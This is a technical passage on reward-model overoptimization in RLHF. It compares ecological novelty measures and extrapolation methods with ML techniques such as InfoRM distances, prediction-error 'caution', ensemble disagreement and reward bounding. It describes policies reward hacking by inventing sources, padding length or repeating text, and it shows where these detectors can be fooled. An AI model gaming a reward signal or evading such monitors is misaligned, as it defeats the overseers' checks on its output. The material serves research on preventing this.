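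Suppose the policy writes a 300-word answer with three hedges and invents all of its sources. Its features exactly match those of the middle training answer in the example. Its dissimilarity index, Shape value and combination part in ExDet are all 0, and its MESS is 80, the highest value possible with five training answers. No answer could be more familiar by any of these measures. Adding a feature for invented sources would reveal the difference, but only if someone had thought of that feature beforehand.

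Weighting variables by importance can make the dissimilarity index miss differences in a recorded variable. In Meyer's tutorial, the simulated response depends on six climate variables, but the fitted model gives two of them an importance of zero, including rainfall in the driest month. That rainfall presumably made little difference among the 20 training places, which were all in central Europe. But the formula for the response divides by the square of that rainfall, so it would dominate the result in a place where the driest month has almost no rain. The index would not reflect this difference, because the variable has zero weight.

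Something similar could happen to a reward model whose training answers all cite real sources. The judgments would not train it to distinguish real sources from fake ones, so an index that weights features by their importance to the model would leave out whether a source exists. An unweighted measure such as Shape or MESS would register a change in that feature, but it would also raise more false alarms about features that don't matter.

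## Measuring novelty for a reward model

A species distribution model uses a short list of variables that an ecologist chose, and a novelty measure can use the same list. But a reward model takes in the full text of an answer, so a developer first has to choose which features to compare. One option is a list of named properties, such as length, format and topic. Another is the reward model's hidden state, which has thousands of features. The developer can also train the reward model to compress each answer into a latent space of perhaps a hundred dimensions.

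Named properties are the easiest to use, and all of the ecological measures work on a list of ten or twenty of them. But the list contains only properties that somebody thought of, and training may push the policy toward one that isn't on it. The reward model's last hidden state doesn't depend on a list. The reward model also calculates its score from this state, so a change to an answer that leaves the state the same can't affect the score.

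### What goes wrong with thousands of features

With this many features, a range check flags familiar answers. If n training answers and one new answer come from the same distribution, the new answer has a chance of 2/(n + 1) of falling outside the training range on any one feature. With d independent features, the chance that at least one is out of range is

1 − (1 − 2/(n + 1))^d

MESS gives an answer a negative score if any of its features falls outside the range seen in training. If the features are independent, an ordinary new answer has a 0.4 percent chance of a negative score with 10,000 training answers and 20 features. The chance rises to 56 percent with the 4,096 features of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state, and to nearly 100 percent with those features and only 1,000 training answers. Hidden features are correlated in practice, which makes the problem less severe, but MESS would probably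 still give negative scores to many ordinary answers.

The Mahalanobis distance requires a covariance matrix, which for 4,096 features has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer reference answers than features, the matrix has no inverse and the distance is undefined. Even twice as many answers as features is too few. With 8,192 reference answers and normally distributed features, the squared distance D² averages about 4,096 for the reference answers but about 8,200 for new answers from the same distribution. ExDet compares each new answer's D² with the largest in the reference set, so it would flag nearly all of these new answers as novel combinations. With 128 features and the same 8,192 reference answers, the average D² for new answers is less than 2 percent above the average for reference answers.

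The distance to the nearest training answer also becomes less informative as the number of features grows. With two independent, normally distributed features and 10,000 training answers, the nearest training answer is typically less than 2 percent as far away as the average one. With 4,096 such features, it is only about 4 percent closer than the average, so every answer looks about equally isolated. Correlations between features help with this too, because they reduce the number of directions in which answers vary much.

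A small latent space avoids most of these statistical problems, but it can lose the feature that matters. If the judged answers all cited real sources, as in the earlier example, the latent space may not separate real sources from invented ones, and then no distance measured in it can reflect the difference. Earlier layers probably retain more of what the network learned in pretraining, but using them means working with thousands of features again, which brings back the statistical problems.

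The ecological measures would therefore need different things to work on a reward model.

| Measure | Problem with a full hidden state | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| MESS | Many familiar answers are out of range on some feature | A short list of named properties |
| ExDet | The same, and a poor covariance estimate | A small latent space and far more reference answers than features |
| Mobility-oriented parity | One feature out of range sets the similarity to zero | A version without that rule |
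| Shape | A poor covariance estimate | A small latent space and a limit chosen by testing |
| Dissimilarity index, area of applicability | Nearly equal distances | A small latent space, importance weights, and folds that hold out whole policies |
| Count of neighbors | Nearly equal distances | The same, plus a stored representation of every training answer |

The area of applicability looks the most useful of these, because its threshold comes from a test of the reward model itself. Adding MESS on a few named properties would take little extra work and would be worthwhile, because it can pick up a property that the latent space has not preserved.

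### Distance in a compressed latent space

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model with a small latent space and used it to look for overoptimization. Their method, InfoRM, adds an information bottleneck, a training penalty on how much the latent space retains about each answer. The network converts an answer into a mean m and a standard deviation s for each of 128 or 256 latent features. It then draws a value for each feature from the corresponding normal distribution, and a small second network turns these values into a score.

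The training loss for a pair of answers is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + β × (KL of chosen + KL of rejected)

Each KL term measures how far an answer's latent distribution is from a standard normal one. For one feature it equals ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). A feature with m = 0 and s = 1 for every answer has a KL term of zero, but it carries no information about the answer. If an answer has m = 2 and s = 1, the feature's KL term is 2, which adds 0.2 to the loss at the setting that worked best, β = 0.1. A reward model that predicts every judgment at 50% has a loss of 0.69 from the first part of the formula. The network therefore keeps information about an answer only if it improves the predicted judgments enough to offset the added KL loss.

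To measure novelty, Miao and colleagues calculate the mean and covariance matrix of the latent features of the starting policy's answers. They then calculate each trained-policy answer's Mahalanobis distance from that mean, as in the combination part of ExDet. If the starting policy's latent features are normally distributed, the squared distance, D², follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. With 128 features, D² would average 128 for the starting policy's answers, and only 1 percent of them would exceed 168. The test flags any answer above 168, and the share of the trained policy's answers that are flagged is the Mahalanobis outlier probability.

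Miao and colleagues abbreviate Mahalanobis outlier probability to MOP, which is also ecology's abbreviation for mobility-oriented parity. A high mobility-oriented parity means that a single case is familiar, while a high Mahalanobis outlier probability means that many of a policy's answers are unfamiliar.

The 1 percent false alarm rate is approximate. Miao and colleagues remove the most extreme reference answers to make the reference set look more normal. This shrinks the covariance matrix, so the test flags more answers. They also transform the latent features, which makes the outliers easier to see.

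The tests covered four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labeled an answer as reward hacking if it was very repetitive, refused a harmless request, or went off topic. With every model and dataset, the answers labeled as reward hacking lay far from the starting policy's answers in InfoRM's latent space, while the trained policy's other answers stayed close. When the policy trained against a standard reward model, the outlier probability stayed low at first, then rose sharply around when GPT-4's ratings of the answers fell.

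These failures are obvious, and an answer that repeats the same sentence many times should look unusual by almost any measure. The test might do worse on a well-written answer that contains a false claim. The plots also don't show what share of flagged answers would be false alarms in practice.

The choice of space and distance made a large difference. In a comparison on one dataset with Llama 2, hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily when measured by straight-line distance, and cosine distance, which compares only directions, was close to zero for all of them. In the latent space of a standard reward model, the outliers were scattered and often unrelated to hacking. A developer therefore can't expect the same results from applying the test to an existing reward model's hidden state. But InfoRM can monitor a policy that trains against another reward model, as it did in these experiments.

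Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a penalty, so that the policy maximizes the score minus γ times D. They justify this as a form of pessimism, meaning that the policy should count on the lowest score consistent with the data. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of the latent features h, measured from their mean, and that the data place the true weights w near the estimate ŵ, with

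(w − ŵ)ᵀ Σ (w − ŵ) ≤ B

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the starting policy's features, and B sets how uncertain the weights are. The lowest reward this allows for an answer is then

ŵᵀh − √B · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

The second square root is the Mahalanobis distance. The penalty is largest in directions where the reference answers hardly vary, because the data constrain the weights least there.

This argument assumes that the judged answers came from the starting policy. Miao and colleagues trained the starting policies on ShareGPT, which contains users' conversations with ChatGPT, but the reward models on judgments of answers by Anthropic's models. InfoRM's distance therefore measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and an answer can be close to that point but unlike anything the annotators judged. The argument also assumes that the score is a weighted sum, but InfoRM calculates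 it with a small nonlinear network.

GPT-4 compared policies trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty against several alternatives. The results for Llama 2 below are the percentages of comparisons won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8 won, 10.9 lost | 65.8 won, 6.4 lost |
| Standard reward model, KL penalty | 66.3 won, 9.6 lost | 42.8 won, 16.1 lost |
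| Lowest score from several reward models | 45.5 won, 16.7 lost | 51.3 won, 14.9 lost |
| InfoRM without a penalty | 28.2 won, 24.2 lost | 39.2 won, 16.3 lost |
| InfoRM, KL penalty | 57.0 won, 13.0 lost | 30.0 won, 24.2 lost |

On the helpfulness prompts, adding the distance penalty made little difference, so most of the advantage came from the bottleneck training. The penalty helped more on the harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone had still allowed some hacking. The outlier probability stayed low with the penalty, but this is weak evidence that the penalty prevented hacking, because a policy trained to keep D small will produce few outliers whether or not its answers are good. GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence because they don't use D.

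### Prediction error as a sign of novelty

A distance needs a reference set and a formula. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, replace both with a small neural network that learns what familiar answers look like. They call the method caution because it reverses curiosity, a technique in reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. The method has four steps:

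1. Freeze the reward model and choose one of its layers.
2. Have the policy write answers to a set of training prompts. Nobody needs to judge them.
3. Train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the chosen layer's hidden state for each answer.
4. When scoring a new answer, subtract a multiple of the predictor's squared error from the reward model's score.

The predictor was trained only on typical answers, so its error should be larger on unusual ones. Measuring novelty by this error requires no covariance matrix or search for neighbors, and it takes about as much compute as scoring the answer a second time.

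Yu and colleagues tested caution on best-of-n, sampling up to 512 answers per prompt from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the predictor only on prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder problems, and BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Choose the answer by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
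|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Lowest prediction error | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Score minus error | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline. The gains of 4.2 and 15.5 percent that Yu and colleagues report are relative. In absolute terms, peak accuracy with caution was 3.3 percentage points above the reward model's peak and 11.1 points above its accuracy at 512 answers. They also describe the improvement with n as monotonic, although accuracy with caution fell by 1.5 points after its peak.

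On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most predictable answer worked best. This shows a weakness in the reward model, whose highest-scoring answer out of 512 to a BigBench-Hard question was almost never correct. It also suggests that typical answers were more often right, which may not be true for other tasks. Part of the benefit may come from format. The prompts asked for the final number after a special marker, and in one example the reward model gave the highest score out of 1,000 answers to a long, wrong solution without the marker. Caution moved that answer down to 996th place, but a simple check for the marker would also have caught it.

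The choice of features mattered here as well. When the predictor had to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's hidden state, accuracy at 512 answers was at most 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for the best setting of caution in the same test. More accurate predictors did not detect novelty better. Larger predictors had about half the error of small ones on familiar answers, but their final accuracy was 78 to 80 percent, compared with 81 to 82 percent for the small ones. Yu and colleagues think the larger predictors also learned to predict unusual answers, which removes the signal.

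Caution provably beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting where the reward model is exactly right in a few familiar directions of feature space and wrong only in the others. This assumption rules out errors on familiar answers. Like InfoRM, caution uses the policy's own answers to define what is familiar. In best-of-n, all the candidates come from the policy, so a large prediction error means that an answer is unusual for the policy. The error doesn't measure how much the answer differs from those judged to train the reward model, and good answers can be unusual too.

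### Disagreement among reward models

Several reward models trained on the same judgments should agree on answers like those in the data. On unfamiliar answers, the data don't determine the score, so small differences in training can change it. A developer can treat this disagreement as a sign of novelty, and can also combine the scores of the group, called an ensemble, into a more reliable one. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles reduced overoptimization when a gold model supplied the labels. They compared three ways of combining the scores, using the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

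Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles with human preference data in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

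The 25 models performed similarly on ordinary test data. On a summarization task, for example, the largest ones averaged 71.4 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best, on both summarization and helpfulness. Reinforcement learning increased this disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty. Disagreement therefore grows as a policy moves away from the data, as a novelty signal should.

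Reward models disagreed less when they shared pretraining. When one reward model picked the best of n answers, others fine-tuned from the same pretrained model also rated those answers highly, while those fine-tuned from different pretrained models rated them much lower. The models that shared pretraining had inherited some of the same errors. Ensembles of five models with different pretraining therefore resisted overoptimization better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models.

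Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble is meaningful only if their scores share a zero point. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix one, so two models could rank every answer identically and still appear to disagree. For the same reason, the ensemble's lowest or median score means little without a correction. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero.

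Averaging can also help by reducing extreme errors. McKinney and colleagues tried it in a small grid-like environment. A five-member ensemble hardly changed how well the original policy did, but every new policy trained on the ensemble did at least as well as the original. Single reward models had mistakenly given very high scores to some states outside the data. These errors differed between members, so averaging lowered the highest mistaken scores a policy could find.

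### Why a whole ensemble can make the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did not solve the problem. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote ones that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. The ensembles rewarded these faults because all their members had learned to do so from the same data. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, five reward models can all learn to reward length, and they will give a padded answer similarly high scores.

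Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics. Each of J reward models scores an answer as

score = quality + c + u

where c is an error that all members share and u is the member's own error, independent of the others. Averaging the scores leaves c untouched and shrinks the rest:

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

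Disagreement here means the variance of the scores within the ensemble. It depends only on u, so it contains no information about the shared error.

For example, suppose five reward models each have an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, their disagreement is 0.8 and the error of their average has a variance of 0.2. If half of the variance is shared, disagreement falls to 0.4 even though the variance of the average's error rises to 0.6. Adding more members wouldn't help much, because even the average of an infinite ensemble would have an error variance of 0.5, the same as the average of two independent reward models.

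When averaged reward-model scores are used to select the best of K answers, errors the models share make averaging less effective at preventing overestimation. If the errors have no constant bias and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the error in the averaged score. With 64 answers, this limit is 2.9 standard deviations of a single model's error for one reward model, 1.3 for five independent models, and 2.2 for five that share half of their error variance.

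A better formula for disagreement cannot fix this. Afrin and Shihab prove it by adding some amount to an answer's quality and subtracting the same amount from every member's error. The scores stay the same, so nothing calculated from them can distinguish the two cases. If all five members give a padded answer a score of 2, the answer's quality may be 2 with no error, or 0 with an error of 2 in every member.

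Detecting a shared error requires a measure from outside the ensemble, such as human judgments. If that measure is noisy, the noise looks like a shared error because it shifts every member's apparent error by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with independent errors solve this problem. The developer calculates each member's errors against one measure and then against the other, and the covariance between the two sets of errors leaves out the noise. A checkable answer and a human judgment would be a good pair, but two related language models would not, because the models' own errors may be correlated.

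High disagreement can also be a false alarm, because the ensemble members' independent errors partly cancel when averaged. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, and using disagreement to choose which answers to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, and later results from Eisenstein and colleagues support that explanation.

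Some newer methods estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs a probability distribution over scores, from which a developer can derive a more cautious score for training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to predict several quantiles of the reward and uses the width of the interval between a high and a low quantile to measure uncertainty. It then adjusts these intervals on held-out data until they contain the intended share of the true values. Like any held-out test, this calibration may not stay accurate after the policy changes.

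### Ensembles in ecology

Ecologists also use ensembles, often because they believe ensembles transfer better than single models. Their ensembles usually combine different algorithms, such as regressions, neural networks and decision trees, so the members are more varied than reward models that differ by a random seed. *Testing whether ensemble modelling is advantageous for maximising predictive performance* (Hao, Elith and colleagues, 2020) compared ensembles of eight algorithms with their individual members, using records of 14 eucalypt species from 32,256 sites in southeastern Australia.

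In the first test, Hao and colleagues divided the map into squares about 83 kilometers wide and held out a fifth of the squares at a time. The ensembles had a higher AUC than every member, but the difference was 0.03 or less for all except the two weakest. A single model, boosted regression trees, matched the ensembles once they had tuned its settings carefully instead of using the software's defaults.

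In the second test, they held out the northernmost or southernmost fifth of the map, which they could do for only four species. This time, the carefully adjusted model did better than the ensembles. For three of the four species, one of the eight members with default settings also did better than the ensembles. This member was a regression method that joins straight-line segments. Few of the held-out places had environments outside the training range, so the test involved little extrapolation even though the places were distant. Hao and colleagues suspect that some members had fitted local patterns too closely and that the ensembles inherited this problem.

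Crimmins and colleagues (2013) and Zhu and Peterson (2017) tested transfer to new environments and found ensembles no better than single models. Marmion and colleagues (2009) did find an advantage, but they tested the models on held-out data from the same place and time as the training data. The different algorithms in an ensemble still learn from the same records and variables, so they can share errors that come from those.

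These ecological studies measured the accuracy of the ensemble's combined prediction. They don't show whether disagreement between its members can identify where that prediction is likely to be wrong. The results therefore give reason to doubt that averaging reward models will make scores reliable on unfamiliar answers, but disagreement between the models might still work as a warning sign.

### When the closest policy was exploited most

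All of these signals rest on the assumption that a reward model is safer to optimize near its training data. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with the opposite result. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, using DPO with a different value of β for each. A higher β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each copy further by reinforcement learning against three reward models trained on the same dataset, and used accuracy on GSM8K as the true reward.

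They measured distance as the cosine distance between the hidden state of a new answer and the average hidden state of the reward models' training answers. They measured damage by dividing the proxy and true rewards by their starting values and adding up how much the proxy exceeded the true reward during training.

| β | Distance from training data | Disagreement | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | about 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
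| 1.000 | between the two | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | about 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

Disagreement among the reward models correctly ranked the three policies by how much damage they did. Distance from the training data ranked them in reverse, since the closest policy did the most damage.

The paper is inconsistent about this result. The text and a summary figure report that high-β policies wrote answers closer to the training data, but the conclusion and the caption of the mechanism diagram attribute the damage to answers outside the training distribution. The proposed cause is that a high β makes the policy's answers less varied, yet the measured randomness of the three policies was almost identical. The appendix also derives that randomness should increase with β, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires.

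Three settings are also too few for a firm conclusion. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with p below 0.05, but three values in random order will be perfectly increasing one time in six. Their β also set the strength of the penalty during reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the starting policy from that of the penalty. The damage measure is unstable too. For the lowest β, the gap between proxy and true reward at one point reached minus 3 million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting accuracy of almost zero.

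The distance measure may explain part of the paradox. Cosine distance from an average ignores how the features vary together, and it failed to separate hacked answers from normal ones in tests by Miao and colleagues. The difference between 0.163 and 0.175 is also small. Repeating the experiment with more values of β, a fixed penalty during reinforcement learning and a distance that accounts for correlation would show whether the paradox is real. It could be real, because a reward model can also make mistakes on familiar answers, and a policy that stays close to the data can still learn to exploit those mistakes.

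## What models predict outside their training range

An unfamiliar answer causes harm only if the reward model scores it wrongly. If an answer is longer than any in the training data, the training judgments don't determine its score, so the score depends largely on the kind of function the model fits.

Suppose the true quality of an answer depends only on its length L, in hundreds of words, and equals L − L²/12. Quality then rises up to 600 words and falls beyond that. Annotators have judged answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, with qualities of 0.92, 1.67, 2.25, 2.67 and 2.92. Four kinds of model fitted to those five values give these predictions:

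| Model | 500 words | 800 words | 1,300 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 2.92 | 2.67 | −1.08 |
| Straight line, 0.58 + 0.5L | 3.08 | 4.58 | 7.08 |
| Quadratic, with the last value measured 0.2 too high | 3.09 | 3.56 | 2.16 |
| Saturating curve, 4(1 − 0.77^L) | 2.92 | 3.51 | 3.87 |
| Decision tree | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.92 |

All four rise from 100 to 500 words, so each ranks all ten pairs of training answers correctly. A test of pairwise accuracy on those lengths would therefore give all four the same score, even though their predictions at 1,300 words differ by almost 5 points.

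The quadratic has the right form, so it would recover the true curve from exact data. But its predictions outside the range of the data are very sensitive to small errors. The fitted peak moves from 600 words to about 790 if the value for 500 words is 0.2 too high, and to about 510 if it is 0.2 too low.

### Extrapolation in species distribution models

Ecologists see the same differences between model types. In a logistic regression, a linear temperature term pushes predicted suitability toward 0 or 1 as the temperature moves further outside the training range. A quadratic term eventually makes suitability fall in both directions, or rise in both if the fitted curve opens upward. The decision trees in a random forest split cases at thresholds such as 24 °C, so the prediction stays flat beyond the outermost threshold.

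The developers of Shape, one of the novelty measures described earlier, illustrate this with *Ligustrum lucidum*, an invasive privet. They fitted six algorithms to the same records and plotted predicted suitability against annual temperature and rainfall. Within the climates of the training data, the six plots were similar. Outside them, a generalized additive model (a regression built from smooth curves), a random forest, and MaxEnt with no restriction on extrapolation predicted unrealistically high suitability in extremely hot and wet conditions. A Gaussian process and a support vector machine predicted moderately high suitability for combinations of temperature and rainfall far from any in the data. A random forest's predictions stay flat outside the data because it extends whatever it predicted at the edge. That value can be high, as it was here, so a flat prediction isn't necessarily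 a cautious one.

MaxEnt lets the user choose how it predicts outside the training range. For example, if the warmest training site is at 25 °C and has a predicted suitability of 0.6, extending the fitted trend would raise the prediction to 0.8 at 30 °C.

| Option | How it works | Suitability at 30 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Free extrapolation | Follow the fitted trend | 0.8 |
| Clamping | Treat 30 °C as 25 °C | 0.6 |
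| Fading | Clamp, then subtract the difference that clamping made | 0.4 |
| No extrapolation | Set suitability to zero | 0 |

Clamping, MaxEnt's default, replaces any value outside the training range with the nearest training minimum or maximum, as Kass (2021) explains in a user-group discussion, *Avoid extrapolation*. Another discussion in the same group, *Clamping Yet Again*, ranks setting suitability to zero as more conservative than fading, and refusing to predict as more conservative still, but recommends none of them as best practice. *The Big Caveat*, part of a course by GBIF, an international network for biodiversity data, warns that clamping may predict too little. That would happen if a rising trend continued past the edge of the training range. If the true response turns downward there, clamping predicts too much.

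According to *Interpreting clamping and Mess analysis*, clamping changes little where the fitted curve has already flattened at the edge of the data, even if the new climate is very different from the training climate. The flat part may still be wrong, because it comes from the training data alone. Ecologists have not settled which algorithm and settings to use. In *Strategies for extrapolating with biodiversity models*, Kass (2026) lists large differences between algorithms as a problem and proposes a framework for controlling them.

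### Why a ReLU network becomes linear

A reward model is a neural network, and its behavior outside the data is harder to read from its formula. The simplest case is a network of ReLU units, each of which computes max(0, wx + b). The output of one unit is flat on one side of a kink and a straight line on the other. A network with one hidden layer adds up such pieces. For example, this one fits the five judged answers well:

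score = 0.25 + 0.67 · max(0, L) − 0.34 · max(0, L − 3)

The network's score rises by 0.67 per hundred words up to 300 words and by 0.33 per hundred after that. Its error on the training answers never exceeds 0.09. Because the network has no kinks beyond 300 words, the score keeps rising at the same rate and reaches 5.6 at 1,300 words, where the true quality is −1.1. More units would fit the curve more closely between 100 and 500 words, but nothing in training would make the score bend downward at 600.

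Any ReLU network has a finite number of kinks, so it must eventually become linear. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that this happens soon after inputs leave the training range. They prove that the slope of a very wide two-layer network approaches a constant along any straight line outward from the origin, and that the difference from that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. The proof assumes squared-error loss and very small training steps. In experiments with other depths, widths and learning rates, a straight line explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the networks' predictions outside the training range. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

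The networks extrapolated linear functions well, but only if the training data extended in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when some features took only positive values or never varied. Xu and colleagues connect this to spurious correlations, which leave some combinations of features out of the data. If every long answer in the preference data has headings, a network may extrapolate wrongly to long answers without them, even if people's preferences are linear in length and headings.

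The result doesn't carry over directly to a modern reward model, which is a transformer with other kinds of units. Xu and colleagues found that networks with tanh units, which level off, extrapolated tanh-shaped functions well if the training range was wide enough, but did not extrapolate other functions well. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), small transformers trained on inputs between 0 and 1 learned to continue straight lines from examples in the prompt. Their predictions failed abruptly on inputs between −1 and 0, although the numbers were no larger in magnitude and the function was still a line. A transformer may therefore fail to extend even a linear trend.

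Many language models also rescale the last hidden state to a fixed size before the final layer, so a reward model built on one of them has a highest possible score. But that limit could be far above any score in the training data, so it offers little protection.

### When predictions drift toward a constant

Other experiments found that neural networks' predictions can approach a constant instead of growing linearly without limit. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on seven image datasets and one dataset of product reviews, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The predictions became more alike and usually moved toward the single value that would minimize the training loss if the network predicted it for every input. For squared error, that value is the average training label.

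They attribute the drift to how signals pass through the layers. Training shapes each layer's weights to respond to patterns common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed constants determine most of the output.

The two findings probably describe different kinds of novelty. Xu and colleagues moved along a line away from the data, which makes the features larger, while Kang and colleagues kept the inputs within a fixed size in their theory. Tripling an answer's length may be more like the first case, and switching to a strange style more like the second.

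Reverting to a constant prediction can make decisions safer. In an experiment by Kang and colleagues, a network predicted the reward for naming the object in a picture: +1 for a correct name, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common objects, the average reward for each name is −3.5. As the pictures became noisier, the predictions moved toward −3.5 for every name and 0 for declining, so the system declined more often. An ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures did not default to declining and kept guessing.

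A reward model trained on comparisons may also lack a safe default, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine the constant that scores approach on unfamiliar answers. If that constant is higher than the scores of good familiar answers, the policy can increase its reward by writing unfamiliar ones. Eisenstein and colleagues added a loss term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero, which would also set this constant to zero. Unfamiliar answers would then score about average, below good familiar ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works.

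For a policy in training, the exceptions matter more than the rule. When Kang and colleagues altered images to fool a classifier, its predictions were further from the constant than on ordinary images. Another network, which estimated people's ages, gave higher estimates as speckled noise increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Policy training resembles the attack on the classifier because it searches for whatever raises the score. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains policies to find unfamiliar answers with high scores, then uses those answers as new training data.

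A reward model for language can lose accuracy outside its training data without all its scores collapsing to one value. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a proxy reward model agreed with a gold model on 72 to 76 percent of pairs when its training data supported the answers, and on 58 to 62 percent when the data did not. If its scores had all collapsed, it would have done no better than chance.

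### The length each policy would choose

The shape of a reward model's curve outside the data matters because the policy responds to it. The policy earns more reward with each step further out if the score keeps rising, but not if the score stays constant.

To see how much difference this makes, suppose the starting policy's answers have a mean length of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100, with a normal distribution. By the earlier formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β, the most common length then satisfies

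L − 3 = (slope of the score at L) / β

The straight line fitted earlier has a slope of 0.5 everywhere, so the most common length is 3 + 0.5/β. The saturating curve has a slope of 1.05 · 0.77^L, which shrinks as answers get longer. A third reward uses the straight line but clamps length at 500 words. Its slope is zero beyond that, so the most common length is 500 words for any β below 0.25. The table gives the most common length under each reward and the true quality at that length.

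| β | Straight line | Saturating curve | Straight line, length clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 words, quality 2.7 | 380 words, quality 2.6 | 400 words, quality 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 800 words, quality 2.7 | 550 words, quality 3.0 | 500 words, quality 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 1,300 words, quality −1.1 | 670 words, quality 3.0 | 500 words, quality 2.9 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of curve hardly matters because the policy stays within the range of the data. With a weak penalty, the straight line leads to answers far worse than the original 300-word ones, which had a quality of 2.25. The saturating curve is also wrong beyond 600 words. It does better than the straight line, but it too fails once the penalty is weak enough. At β = 0.01, the policy writes answers of about 1,020 words, with a quality of 1.5.

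Clamping loses a little quality, since the best length is 600 words, but it is the only one of the three that stays safe as β shrinks. It would be a poor choice if people preferred answers of 1,000 words, because the policy would get no extra reward for writing them.

### Bounding the reward

Clamping requires a named input such as length, but a reward model takes the whole text as input, so developers usually limit the score instead. A ceiling on the score works just like clamping when length is the only feature, but not when there are several. For example, an answer with a factual error might score below the ceiling, and the policy could make up the difference by adding padding. If the developer could clamp length, words beyond the training range would not raise the score.

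Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several limits on the reward score in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small open language model, against a reward model that ranked about 70 percent of test pairs correctly. Without a limit, the score kept rising while the policy won fewer and fewer comparisons with the model it started from. A fixed ceiling on the score reduced this decline, and lower ceilings reduced it more.

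Their preferred method replaces the score with a sigmoid:

reward = σ(score − score of a reference answer)

The reference answer is the starting policy's response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this reward is the predicted probability that an annotator would prefer the new answer to the reference. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, one that scores 3 points higher gets 0.95, and one that scores 6 points higher gets 0.998. The policy therefore gains a lot by becoming somewhat better than the reference, but almost nothing by raising a score that is already very high.

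*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier proposed another way to get diminishing returns. It used the logarithm of such a sigmoid, which levels off for high scores but keeps falling for low ones. Fu and colleagues compared these and other methods after one pass through the training prompts. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, and the win rates below correct for length. The starting policy would score 50 percent.

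| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Clipping to a running mean failed completely, probably because the limits moved with the policy. As scores rose, the mean and the upper limit rose too, so higher scores kept earning more reward. MaxEnt's clamping avoids this because its limits are fixed values taken from the training data. The second-best method also used running values. Its win rate fell during a second pass through the prompts, while the sigmoid's win rate stayed high.

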